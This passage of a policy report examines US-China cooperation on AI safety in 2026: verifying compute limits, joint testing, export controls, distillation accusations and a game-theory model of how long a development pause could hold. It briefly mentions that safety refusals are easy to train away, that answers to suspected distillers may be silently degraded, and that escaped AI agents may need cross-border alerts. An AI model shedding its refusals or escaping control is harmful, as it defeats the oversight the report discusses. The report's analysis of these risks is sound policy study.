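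A country would first declare its large data centres and the number of chips in each. Other countries could compare the list with satellite pictures, electricity use and sales records, and manufacturers could design new chips to report their own location. Monitoring equipment would then show what sort of work the chips were doing. Scher (2026) explains in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that software could classify the work from signs such as the chips' power draw and memory use. Without reading any of the data, the monitors might then be able to tell whether a site is training a new model or running a finished one.

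Governments could express a limit on training as an amount of computing. If the limit were 10²⁴ operations and each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, reaching it would take about 29,000 chip-days. A data centre with 10,000 chips would reach the limit in about three days, but a hidden one with 100 chips would need about 290. Inspectors who watch the big sites therefore accomplish a lot even if they miss some small ones.

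This protection weakens over time. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, after two years the 100 hidden chips could train an equally capable model in about 32 days. Barnett therefore expects that a lasting limit on computing would also require limits on some AI research, which are harder to check.

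A company's training code is among its most valuable secrets, so no company will let inspectors from a rival country read it freely. Scher suggests letting an AI system read the code and report only what matters to the agreement. The company and the inspectors would agree on the reviewing program, and the company would run it on all its code. The inspectors would see only the program's report, which might say that one file contained a forbidden training method or that none did. The Open Skies Treaty similarly limits what inspectors can learn by allowing surveillance planes to carry only certified sensors with a fixed resolution and letting the observed country examine the plane before it takes off.

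The company still needs to know that the reviewing program isn't leaking secrets, and the inspectors need to know that it received all the code and that nobody tricked it. A signed record of the code, kept as the work goes along, could partly address this. A computer can calculate a short fingerprint from any file, and the fingerprint changes if even one letter of the file does. Inspectors who later asked for a file could use its fingerprint to check that it was the one the company had recorded at the time.

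Undeclared data centres are the hardest problem. Scher cites a study which found that developers used the equivalent of fewer than eight leading chips to work out around half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no way to reliably find every cluster of that size. A secret laboratory would probably still want a large data centre to make full use of its discoveries, so Scher recommends checking the training at declared sites for important methods that were not already known.

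### What governments could do now

Scher and Barnett work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers have drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. They have an interest in showing that governments could police such an agreement, but they are frank about the gaps. The table lists some of the methods they discuss.

| Method | What it could confirm | State in 2026 |
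|---|---|---|
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | Whether a secret project exists | Ready; an American financial regulator has paid informants over $2 billion since 2010 |
| Interviews with researchers | Whether they have done forbidden work | Ready; chemical weapons inspectors may interview staff |
| Statements signed by several employees | Whether a company is keeping the rules | Ready, but weak against a skilled cheat |
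| AI review of code | Whether training uses forbidden methods | Similar tools look for bugs and would need adapting |
| Monitoring of chips | Whether a site is training a model | Prototypes |
| Proof of deletion | Whether a dangerous model is gone | Unsolved |

It is hard to prove that a model has been deleted, because ordinary training leaves copies on many machines. The best downloadable models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A promise not to train a dangerous model is therefore much easier to check than a promise to destroy one afterwards.

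The verification methods that are ready depend mostly on people, so they are least reliable where a rival would most want to use them. Someone who reports a secret government laboratory may go to prison, so Scher suggests offering asylum to informants and their families. A legal right to inspect doesn't guarantee inspections. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which cannot refuse, but no member has ever done so.

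Governments also want to know what a rival intends to do with its AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, so that they do not attack first. To be completely reassured, a rival would have to confirm that the American systems it knew about could not or would not threaten it, and that no other such systems existed. Hardware that prevents a model from having certain abilities may still need several years of development. A sincere promise today might also do little to constrain a later American government with far more power.

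But partial reassurance may be enough. Imagine that a rival sees a 30% chance that AI can give one country an overwhelming advantage, a 50% chance that the United States will get it first, and a 40% chance that it will then use it to threaten the rival's survival. The combined chance is 6%. If the rival would attack at anything above 5%, lowering the last estimate from 40% to 30% would reduce the total to 4.5% and prevent a war. Patell and Guest's proposals include regular diplomacy and written rules requiring American AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty. Those measures might make a difference of that size, but they would do little to reassure a rival already certain on all three points.

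Barnett suggests an exchange that would fit easily into the new dialogue between Washington and Beijing. Each government would tell the other where its major AI data centres are and give updates on what its unreleased models can do. Sharing the locations would reveal little, since sites with tens of thousands of chips are hard to hide, and each side could check the list against its own intelligence. But the list would probably omit military sites, and it could help a rival choose targets. The updates are more sensitive and harder to check. A government could begin by reporting only that a model had reached an agreed capability level, for instance in automating AI research, much as an alert through the incident channel could describe an attack without explaining the method.

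### From shared methods to shared results

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, sets out steps for joint work on testing. Countries would begin by exchanging testing methods and running joint evaluations. Later they would gradually explore mutual recognition, in which one country accepts another's test results without repeating the test. The report's contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and several European experts, but no leading American AI company.

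The report also proposes shared test questions, an agreed way of presenting results, and joint red teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) under controlled conditions. Inspectors would check companies' safety promises at three levels, by reading company records, testing how the models behave and, eventually, using technical means such as chips that can prove what they are running.

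Bucknall and colleagues would presumably agree with the World Internet Conference's first step, exchanging established methods, because it is close to writing a protocol. They would be more cautious about the second, joint evaluations, because the Conference names cyberattacks, critical systems and biosecurity among the first subjects for cooperation, and joint tests in those areas can expose a great deal. The steps mainly reflect how much countries would commit to, and a safer plan would also consider how much they would reveal. Joint tests could start with reliability or performance in different languages and leave weapons until last, or leave them out.

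Few countries are ready for the final step anyway. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 40% had relatively stable arrangements for red teaming and similar tests. Fewer than 30% had such arrangements for recognising one another's certificates and settling disputes, or for warning other countries about risks and holding joint exercises.

Mutual recognition saves money, but it also removes a second check. Suppose each country's testers miss one dangerous model in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated. If both countries test every model, they will both miss about one dangerous model in a hundred. If the second country accepts the first one's results instead, about one in ten will get through. That higher rate of misses may be acceptable for tests of translation quality, but both countries should probably keep running their own tests of whether a model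 can help with weapons, even if they trust each other completely.

### What American and Chinese scientists publish together

American and Chinese scientists have worked together on AI safety without waiting for their governments to agree. From 2017 to 2022, American AI safety researchers wrote more papers with co-authors from China than from any other foreign country, according to a count by Bucknall and colleagues, who used data from a research group at Georgetown University. A large majority of the American papers had no foreign co-author. The count stops at 2022 because later data were incomplete, and a paper with American, Chinese and British authors counts once for China and once for Britain. The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025) gives a much larger figure, more than 46,000 joint papers in a decade, but counts papers from all AI research.

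The Georgetown group's documentation, the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Cross-Border Tech Research Metrics*, defines the measure as articles published jointly by researchers associated with two countries. A researcher's country is generally that of their employer or university, so a Chinese citizen at Stanford counts as American. The observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* adds that the safety data exclude non-public research and articles published only in Chinese. A machine-learning model picks out the safety papers using a very broad definition, and it misclassifies some.

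The totals are therefore rough. That analysis found about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, of which 30%, or about 13,500, had American authors. A newer table from the Emerging Technology Observatory lists only 11,829 American articles for 2019 to 2024, even though American output grew over those years, so the group has probably changed its data or how it sorts articles. The same table lists 6,772 articles with Chinese authors, more than for any country except the United States.

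The co-authorship figures show that American and Chinese researchers can do a fair amount of joint research when they intend to publish the results anyway. A government worried about its rival would also need to know how much of that research concerned verification or protocols and how much concerned training better chatbots, which the figures don't show.

### Whether safety can be separated from capability

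The Emerging Technology Observatory says there is no single authoritative definition of AI safety. A sceptic can argue that nobody can cleanly separate safety research from capability research, because a model that reliably does what people want is both safer and more useful. Governments that agreed to share only safety methods would then end up sharing capability methods too. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a fair test of this argument because developers use it to improve both safety and usefulness.

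In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers from a model and choose the better one. Developers train a second model to predict these choices by giving every answer a score. In the usual formula, if answer A has score a and answer B has score b, the chance that people prefer A is

1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

where e is about 2.718. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the chance is about 73%. Developers then adjust the first model so that it gives answers with higher scores.

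This procedure trains for safety and usefulness in the same way. The model learns to refuse if people prefer a refusal to instructions for making a bomb, and it learns to write better programs if they prefer a working program to a broken one. The sceptic is therefore right about sharing RLHF itself, because a country can't share it for safety alone. A rival could learn the method, keep the gain in usefulness and drop the refusals, which Patell and Guest note are easy to train away.

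Two countries could work on the safety of models trained with RLHF without sharing the training method. They could agree on how to measure whether such a model still refuses harmful requests when users try to trick it, since vulnerability to these tricks remains a serious weakness. They could also study how often Chinese and American judges disagree about which answers are harmful, and develop a way for a company to prove that the model it released is the one it tested. None of this would teach a rival much about training a better model, though a detailed list of the tricks that worked would help an attacker. Safety work seems fairly easy to separate from capability work when the joint task is to check a model, but much harder when the task is to improve one.

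Good checks have the side effect of encouraging wider use. A company that can show that its AI agents are reliable will give them more work, and an army may do the same, just as American generals placed nuclear weapons nearer the front once the weapons had locks. A government therefore has a reason to keep its best tests to itself if it mainly fears what a rival could achieve with reliable AI, but a reason to share them if it is more afraid of an accident in the rival's laboratory.

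## How competition limits cooperation

Competition over AI can stop two governments from working together even on a subject that reveals little to the other side. In the autumn of 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI. In the same months the United States tightened its controls on AI chips, China drafted its own controls, and the two argued about whether Chinese companies were stealing from American ones. Their leaders kept meeting, but the rivalry limited what officials could discuss.

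### Chips

American law already restricted sales of the best AI chips to Chinese companies, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a data centre in a country such as Malaysia. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to close this gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires an American licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the centre will give a Chinese company a significant amount of computing power. The department thinks chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil are too likely to end up in China, so sales to those countries also need a licence unless the buyer is an American company or its subsidiary. The stated aim is to make it harder for Chinese companies to train advanced models.

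The rule took effect on the day the two presidents met, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Commerce Department's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, leads the AI talks, so the Treasury was offering China a dialogue while helping to cut off its access to rented chips. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of using national security as a pretext and promised to take any necessary countermeasures, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026).

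Besides causing ill feeling, export controls directly make some kinds of cooperation harder. Most plans for checking an AI agreement begin with each country declaring its large data centres and the chips in them. A Chinese company with smuggled Nvidia chips can't declare them without admitting to smuggling, and an honest count would show Washington how well its controls were working. The November rule may help a little with checking, because data centres must now find out whether Chinese companies own or control their customers, which inspectors would also want to know.

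The controls also limit the bargaining. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said chips and chipmaking equipment were excluded from the September talks. These were the topics Beijing had most consistently wanted to discuss. Excluding them kept a dispute that neither side could settle from taking up the whole meeting, but it also left the Americans with less to offer.

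China proposed its own export controls on 16 October. Its draft list adds 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). It would ban exports of 14 and restrict exports of the other 26. The ban would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or central government functions. Beijing calls the revision routine and says it isn't aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*.

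China was unlikely to share its military agents anyway, so the direct loss to safety research is probably small. Uncertainty about what the export rules cover may do more harm. A Chinese researcher who wants to help foreign colleagues test an agent that runs part of a power grid would have to work out whether explaining its design counts as exporting core technology, and many researchers would decide not to ask.

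Still, neither country's controls have stopped the meetings. The United States tightened its chip rules two weeks before the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, and China attended and signed the declaration anyway. In 2026 the Shenzhen meeting went ahead three days after the new rule. Neither government has confirmed that the AI exchange promised for November took place, and nobody outside them can say whether the rule affected it.

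### The distillation accusations

On 8 September 2026, twelve days before the talks in New York, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale. According to their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had sent American models millions of requests since late 2024 and used the answers to train their own models.

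This practice, distillation, works better when the answers include the model's step-by-step reasoning. American AI companies restrict access from China, so Chinese developers, according to the agencies, went through resellers called "transfer stations", which hide who is asking. The developers also shared bulk-bought subscriptions among teams and switched automatically to another route when a company blocked them. The agencies say this greatly shortened the time needed to build a frontier model, and that DeepSeek's advertised training cost of $5.6 million was misleading because it left out the cost of the data.

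The agencies also judged that the Chinese government was "likely" aware, a weaker claim than saying it gave the orders. China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). But it also defended distillation as a common practice and said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The two governments seem to disagree about what is allowed at least as much as about what happened.

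This matters for joint testing because a safety tester behaves much like a distiller. Both send thousands of systematic questions from a few accounts and want to see the model's reasoning. The agencies advise American companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. If a company spoiled one answer in twenty, a model's score on a maths test would fall from 96% to about 91%, and a Chinese institute testing it through an ordinary account might not know the answers had been altered. Testers could avoid this by registering their accounts with the company first, or by using a model that anyone can download.

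Some of the accused companies have also taken part in international safety work. People from Alibaba contributed to the Singapore Consensus, and Z.AI signed the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu. American researchers who work with either company can now expect questions about it in the United States.

The accusations did not end the diplomacy. The Chinese ministry threatened countermeasures but said in the same statement that it was willing to hold "constructive and professional discussions" with the United States. George Chen, of the consultancy The Asia Group, told Lim and Kok that later meetings could discuss distillation, though he expected little of substance until the two sides trusted each other more.

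### Keeping a lead

Many Americans who take AI risk seriously also think that the United States must stay ahead of China. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for AI companies to slow down for the sake of safety. Lim and Kok report that he also wrote in it that "a Chinese lead in AI would pose grave danger" for the United States and the world. Someone who holds both views will want to slow down only as far as they can without losing the lead. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, is more plainly concerned with the lead. In the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he welcomed the November chip rule partly because it would help protect that lead.

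China says it takes safety seriously but objects to measures that could stop it from catching up. According to Chen, China thinks the main problem is that the United States has a "zero sum" mindset and hopes to widen its lead.

If the best American model scored 90 on an agreed measure of ability and the best Chinese one scored 75, a freeze on development in both countries would keep China 15 points behind for as long as the agreement lasted. A ceiling of 90 would instead let Chinese companies catch up while American ones had to stop. Americans would tend to prefer the freeze and the Chinese the ceiling. Either rule would make AI safer but would also favour one side, so each country could plausibly suspect the other of using safety as an excuse, even if both were sincere.

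The argument for keeping a lead in AI is much weaker if the leading country might lose control of what it builds. Governments that aren't convinced of that danger can still agree on measures that don't change which country is ahead, such as alerts about escaped AI agents or a standard form for test results.

### Companies outside the talks

No AI company took part in the September talks. JPMorgan, at whose headquarters the officials met, had only lent the rooms.

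Trade officials can agree that two countries will warn each other about dangerous incidents, but company engineers know how quickly they can detect one, what they can learn from their records, and whether a fault in one model is likely to affect others. Companies also have reasons to hold back. Manoj Harjani, a researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that an alert system would do little to reduce competition because companies in both countries "will be pressing for an advantage".

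The American side planned to ask AI laboratories in both countries to share information about threats, according to a Nikkei report that Stanciuc cites. Anthropic would then be sharing warnings with Moonshot, which the American agencies accuse of training its Kimi K3 model on data extracted from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A report on how criminals use false accounts to get access to Claude would help Moonshot protect its own service, but it could also help a company that wants to train a model on Claude's outputs open accounts that Anthropic wouldn't notice.

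Governments have good reasons to keep companies out of the first meetings. A chipmaker might lobby for looser export controls, and an AI developer might want its Chinese competitors to stay short of chips. Once governments have agreed on something, they can also compel companies to act, as Washington did when it put export controls on two of Anthropic's models. But they can't order engineers to do something nobody knows how to do, so it would make sense to consult engineers before promising it. The engineers don't need to meet the ministers. In New York, the junior officials kept talking into Monday, after Bessent and He had finished, and technical advisers could have joined them then.

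### Elections and reversals

A government can also withdraw from cooperation because of politics at home. American policy on AI chips has changed direction several times since the start of 2025:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | The outgoing Biden administration publishes a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it will rescind the rule, which nobody ever enforced |
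| January 2026 | The Commerce Department relaxes its review of some chip sales to China |
| November 2026 | It restricts the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and formally repeals the 2025 rule |

In January 2026, the US Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse export licences and began reviewing applications case by case, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The same administration tightened controls that November, so a change of president doesn't explain every shift in policy. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reports that officials disagreed over how to regulate AI chip sales. The department was also under pressure after reports that it had ignored the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China, according to The Straits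 Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026), which adds that Trump often threatens or punishes China over technology before he meets Xi. A Chinese official could read the November rule as a bargaining tactic, an answer to critics in Washington or a settled policy, and each reading would call for a different response.

Congress makes the politics even less predictable. The Republicans lost the midterm elections in November 2026, and Morrison Foerster's lawyers noted predictions that Congress would intensely scrutinize how the administration handles chip smuggling. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected changing politics in Washington to test relations with China. An investigation of one kind of contact can easily spread to another. In 1998, a House committee set up to examine satellite companies went on to investigate the nuclear laboratories. Officials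 remember such cases, and they are more likely to lose their jobs over a meeting that looks like a concession to China than over a safety project they never proposed.

Ng reports that in Shenzhen, Trump told Xi the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge." He meant this as reassurance, but his term ends in January 2029, and cooperation does better when it doesn't depend on two people. The US-China dialogue continues only if somebody decides to hold the next meeting. Britain's AI Safety Institute, which opened under a Conservative government in 2023, had its own staff and budget by the time Labour won the July 2024 election, so it would continue unless a new minister decided to close it. It stayed open, although Labour later changed its name and priorities.

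### Whether talks help the rival

A sceptic would say that some of these obstacles are useful because talks help China catch up. If the American agencies are right, Chinese companies learned a great deal from American models just by posing as customers. Chinese experts who spent a week with American testers could learn which methods work, which dangers worry the Americans most and what the Americans don't yet know. The sceptic could add that every round of talks gives Beijing another chance to ask for better chips, and that a president who wants a successful summit may be tempted to agree.

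So far there is little sign of concessions on chips. The United States kept them out of the talks in September and tightened the rules on them in November. The two countries agreed on a framework for $30 billion of tariff reductions, but in their trade negotiations. The worry that cooperation will help a rival catch up is more serious. It is a good reason to avoid joint work on improving model performance, but not to refuse to exchange telephone numbers.

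Some former American officials argue that talks serve American security even if they produce no agreement. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, told an Asia Society event in July 2026 that talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going", including its successes and failures. She argued that if the US stayed away, it would lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it" (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Bessent made a milder version of this point in September, when he said that more transparency between the two leading AI powers was very important.

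The history of the nuclear laboratories supports Chu, since Washington lost one of its few sources of information about China's weapons programme when contact ended. But publishing her argument may weaken it, because Chinese officials who read that Americans attend to find weaknesses will send people who know little or have orders to say little. China can also learn from the meetings, though Washington probably gains more from an equal exchange, because American companies and government testers publish a lot about their models and China's government publishes much less about its own. That gain still depends on China sending people who can answer questions.

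### How long a pause could hold

The talks of 2026 did not ask either country to stop building more capable models. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies what would happen if two rivals did agree to stop. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, was responding partly to a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for a five-year pause by the United States and China.

The model has a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's ideas, which at first account for about 80% of its progress. If only the leader stops, the follower takes twelve months to catch up, twice its initial lag, because it has fewer ideas left to borrow as the gap narrows. In a simplified version, suppose the gap is 100 points and the follower at first closes 16.7 points a month, 3.4 through its own research and 13.3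 through borrowed ideas. When the gap has shrunk to 50 points, borrowing contributes half as much, and the follower closes about 10 points a month.

If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same and both continue safety research, but they also keep buying chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed grows with its square root, so a country's research capacity doubles every year. A follower that started cheating on the first day would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. A follower that waited two years would start from the same place with four times the research capacity and would need only 5.7 months. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to notice cheating and respond, even though nothing visible has changed.

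To find out when cheating pays, Gan gives each country a value for four outcomes:

- 3.2 for advancing in secret and getting away with it
- 2.5 if both keep the pause
- 1.0 if both race
- 0.6 for waiting while the other advances

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries race. With monitoring, a country that discovers cheating in time resumes development, and the cheating country gets only 1.0 instead of 3.2. If q is the chance of timely discovery, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2q on average. Keeping the pause is worth 2.5, which is more than cheating is worth when q is above about 32%.

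If inspectors discover cheating at an average rate of m times a month, their chance of discovering it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). A 32% chance requires m = 0.383/w, so halving the time available doubles the monitoring needed. Gan sets each country's loss from monitoring at 27 times m. Neither country will accept a loss of more than 1.5, the difference between its payoffs from a shared pause and a race.

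| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Monitoring cost to each country | Still worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | no |

The cost of monitoring passes 1.5 after 18.9 months. If monitoring were half as expensive, cooperation could hold until month 31.8, by which point too little of the model's 36-month pause would remain for a cheating country to catch up. If monitoring were twice as expensive, it would cost 1.72 on the first day and neither country would sign. If a country needed two months to restart its own programme after discovering cheating, the agreement would last only 10.9 months.

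The agreement would last longer if the countries also promised to do equal amounts of safety research and let inspectors check it. This makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable to both. In Gan's example, it extends cooperation from 18.9 to 25.5 months.

Rivals that are closer in strength have less time to cooperate. In the model, a follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement could begin at the standard monitoring cost. Chip controls and defences against distillation could therefore help an agreement last, although they make it harder to negotiate. Halving the rate at which the follower absorbs the leader's ideas adds 2.9 months to its catch-up time, and halving the growth of its research capacity adds 1.3 months. But the controls could push China to do more research of its own. In a version of the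 model where the follower's own research halves the borrowed share of its early progress, cooperation lasts only 2.5 months.

### Invented values and missing costs

Gan's dates are not forecasts, because the values of the four outcomes are invented and the paper says that no evidence guides the most important ones. The results also depend heavily on how dangerous a race is. In the background scenario, a race leads to catastrophe 80% of the time. If governments believed that, the leader would rather stay paused than restart the race, so its threat to respond would not deter anyone. After about six months of safety research, a race would be survivable enough for the threat to be credible, but the agreement would then hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

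The model includes enough monitoring to make cheating unprofitable on average, but a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Few legislatures would approve a treaty on those terms. Cutting that chance to 10% would cost each country about 5.2 on the first day, more than three times what it would be willing to pay.

That cost covers only resources. It leaves out the secrets that inspectors might learn, which could well matter more to the United States and China. The model also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, but seismologists spent years arguing over which tremors were earthquakes and which were nuclear tests.

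Two other assumptions may make Gan's model too pessimistic. It treats the growth of computing power as fixed, but negotiators could slow it by limiting purchases of new chips as well as training. The model also assumes that a country loses once its rival overtakes it. Under Gan's numbers, a leader that kept to the full pause while the follower cheated would fall behind, restart on schedule and still be the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field. If the goal is to build that AI first, the follower has much less reason to cheat.

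Even where the model allows an agreement, a race is just as possible, because each country still does best to race if it expects the other to. In the model, growing computing power also gives countries a reason to abandon an agreement not to race. That doesn't apply to the arrangements that Washington and Beijing were discussing in 2026, such as an incident alert, which doesn't require either country to stop anything.
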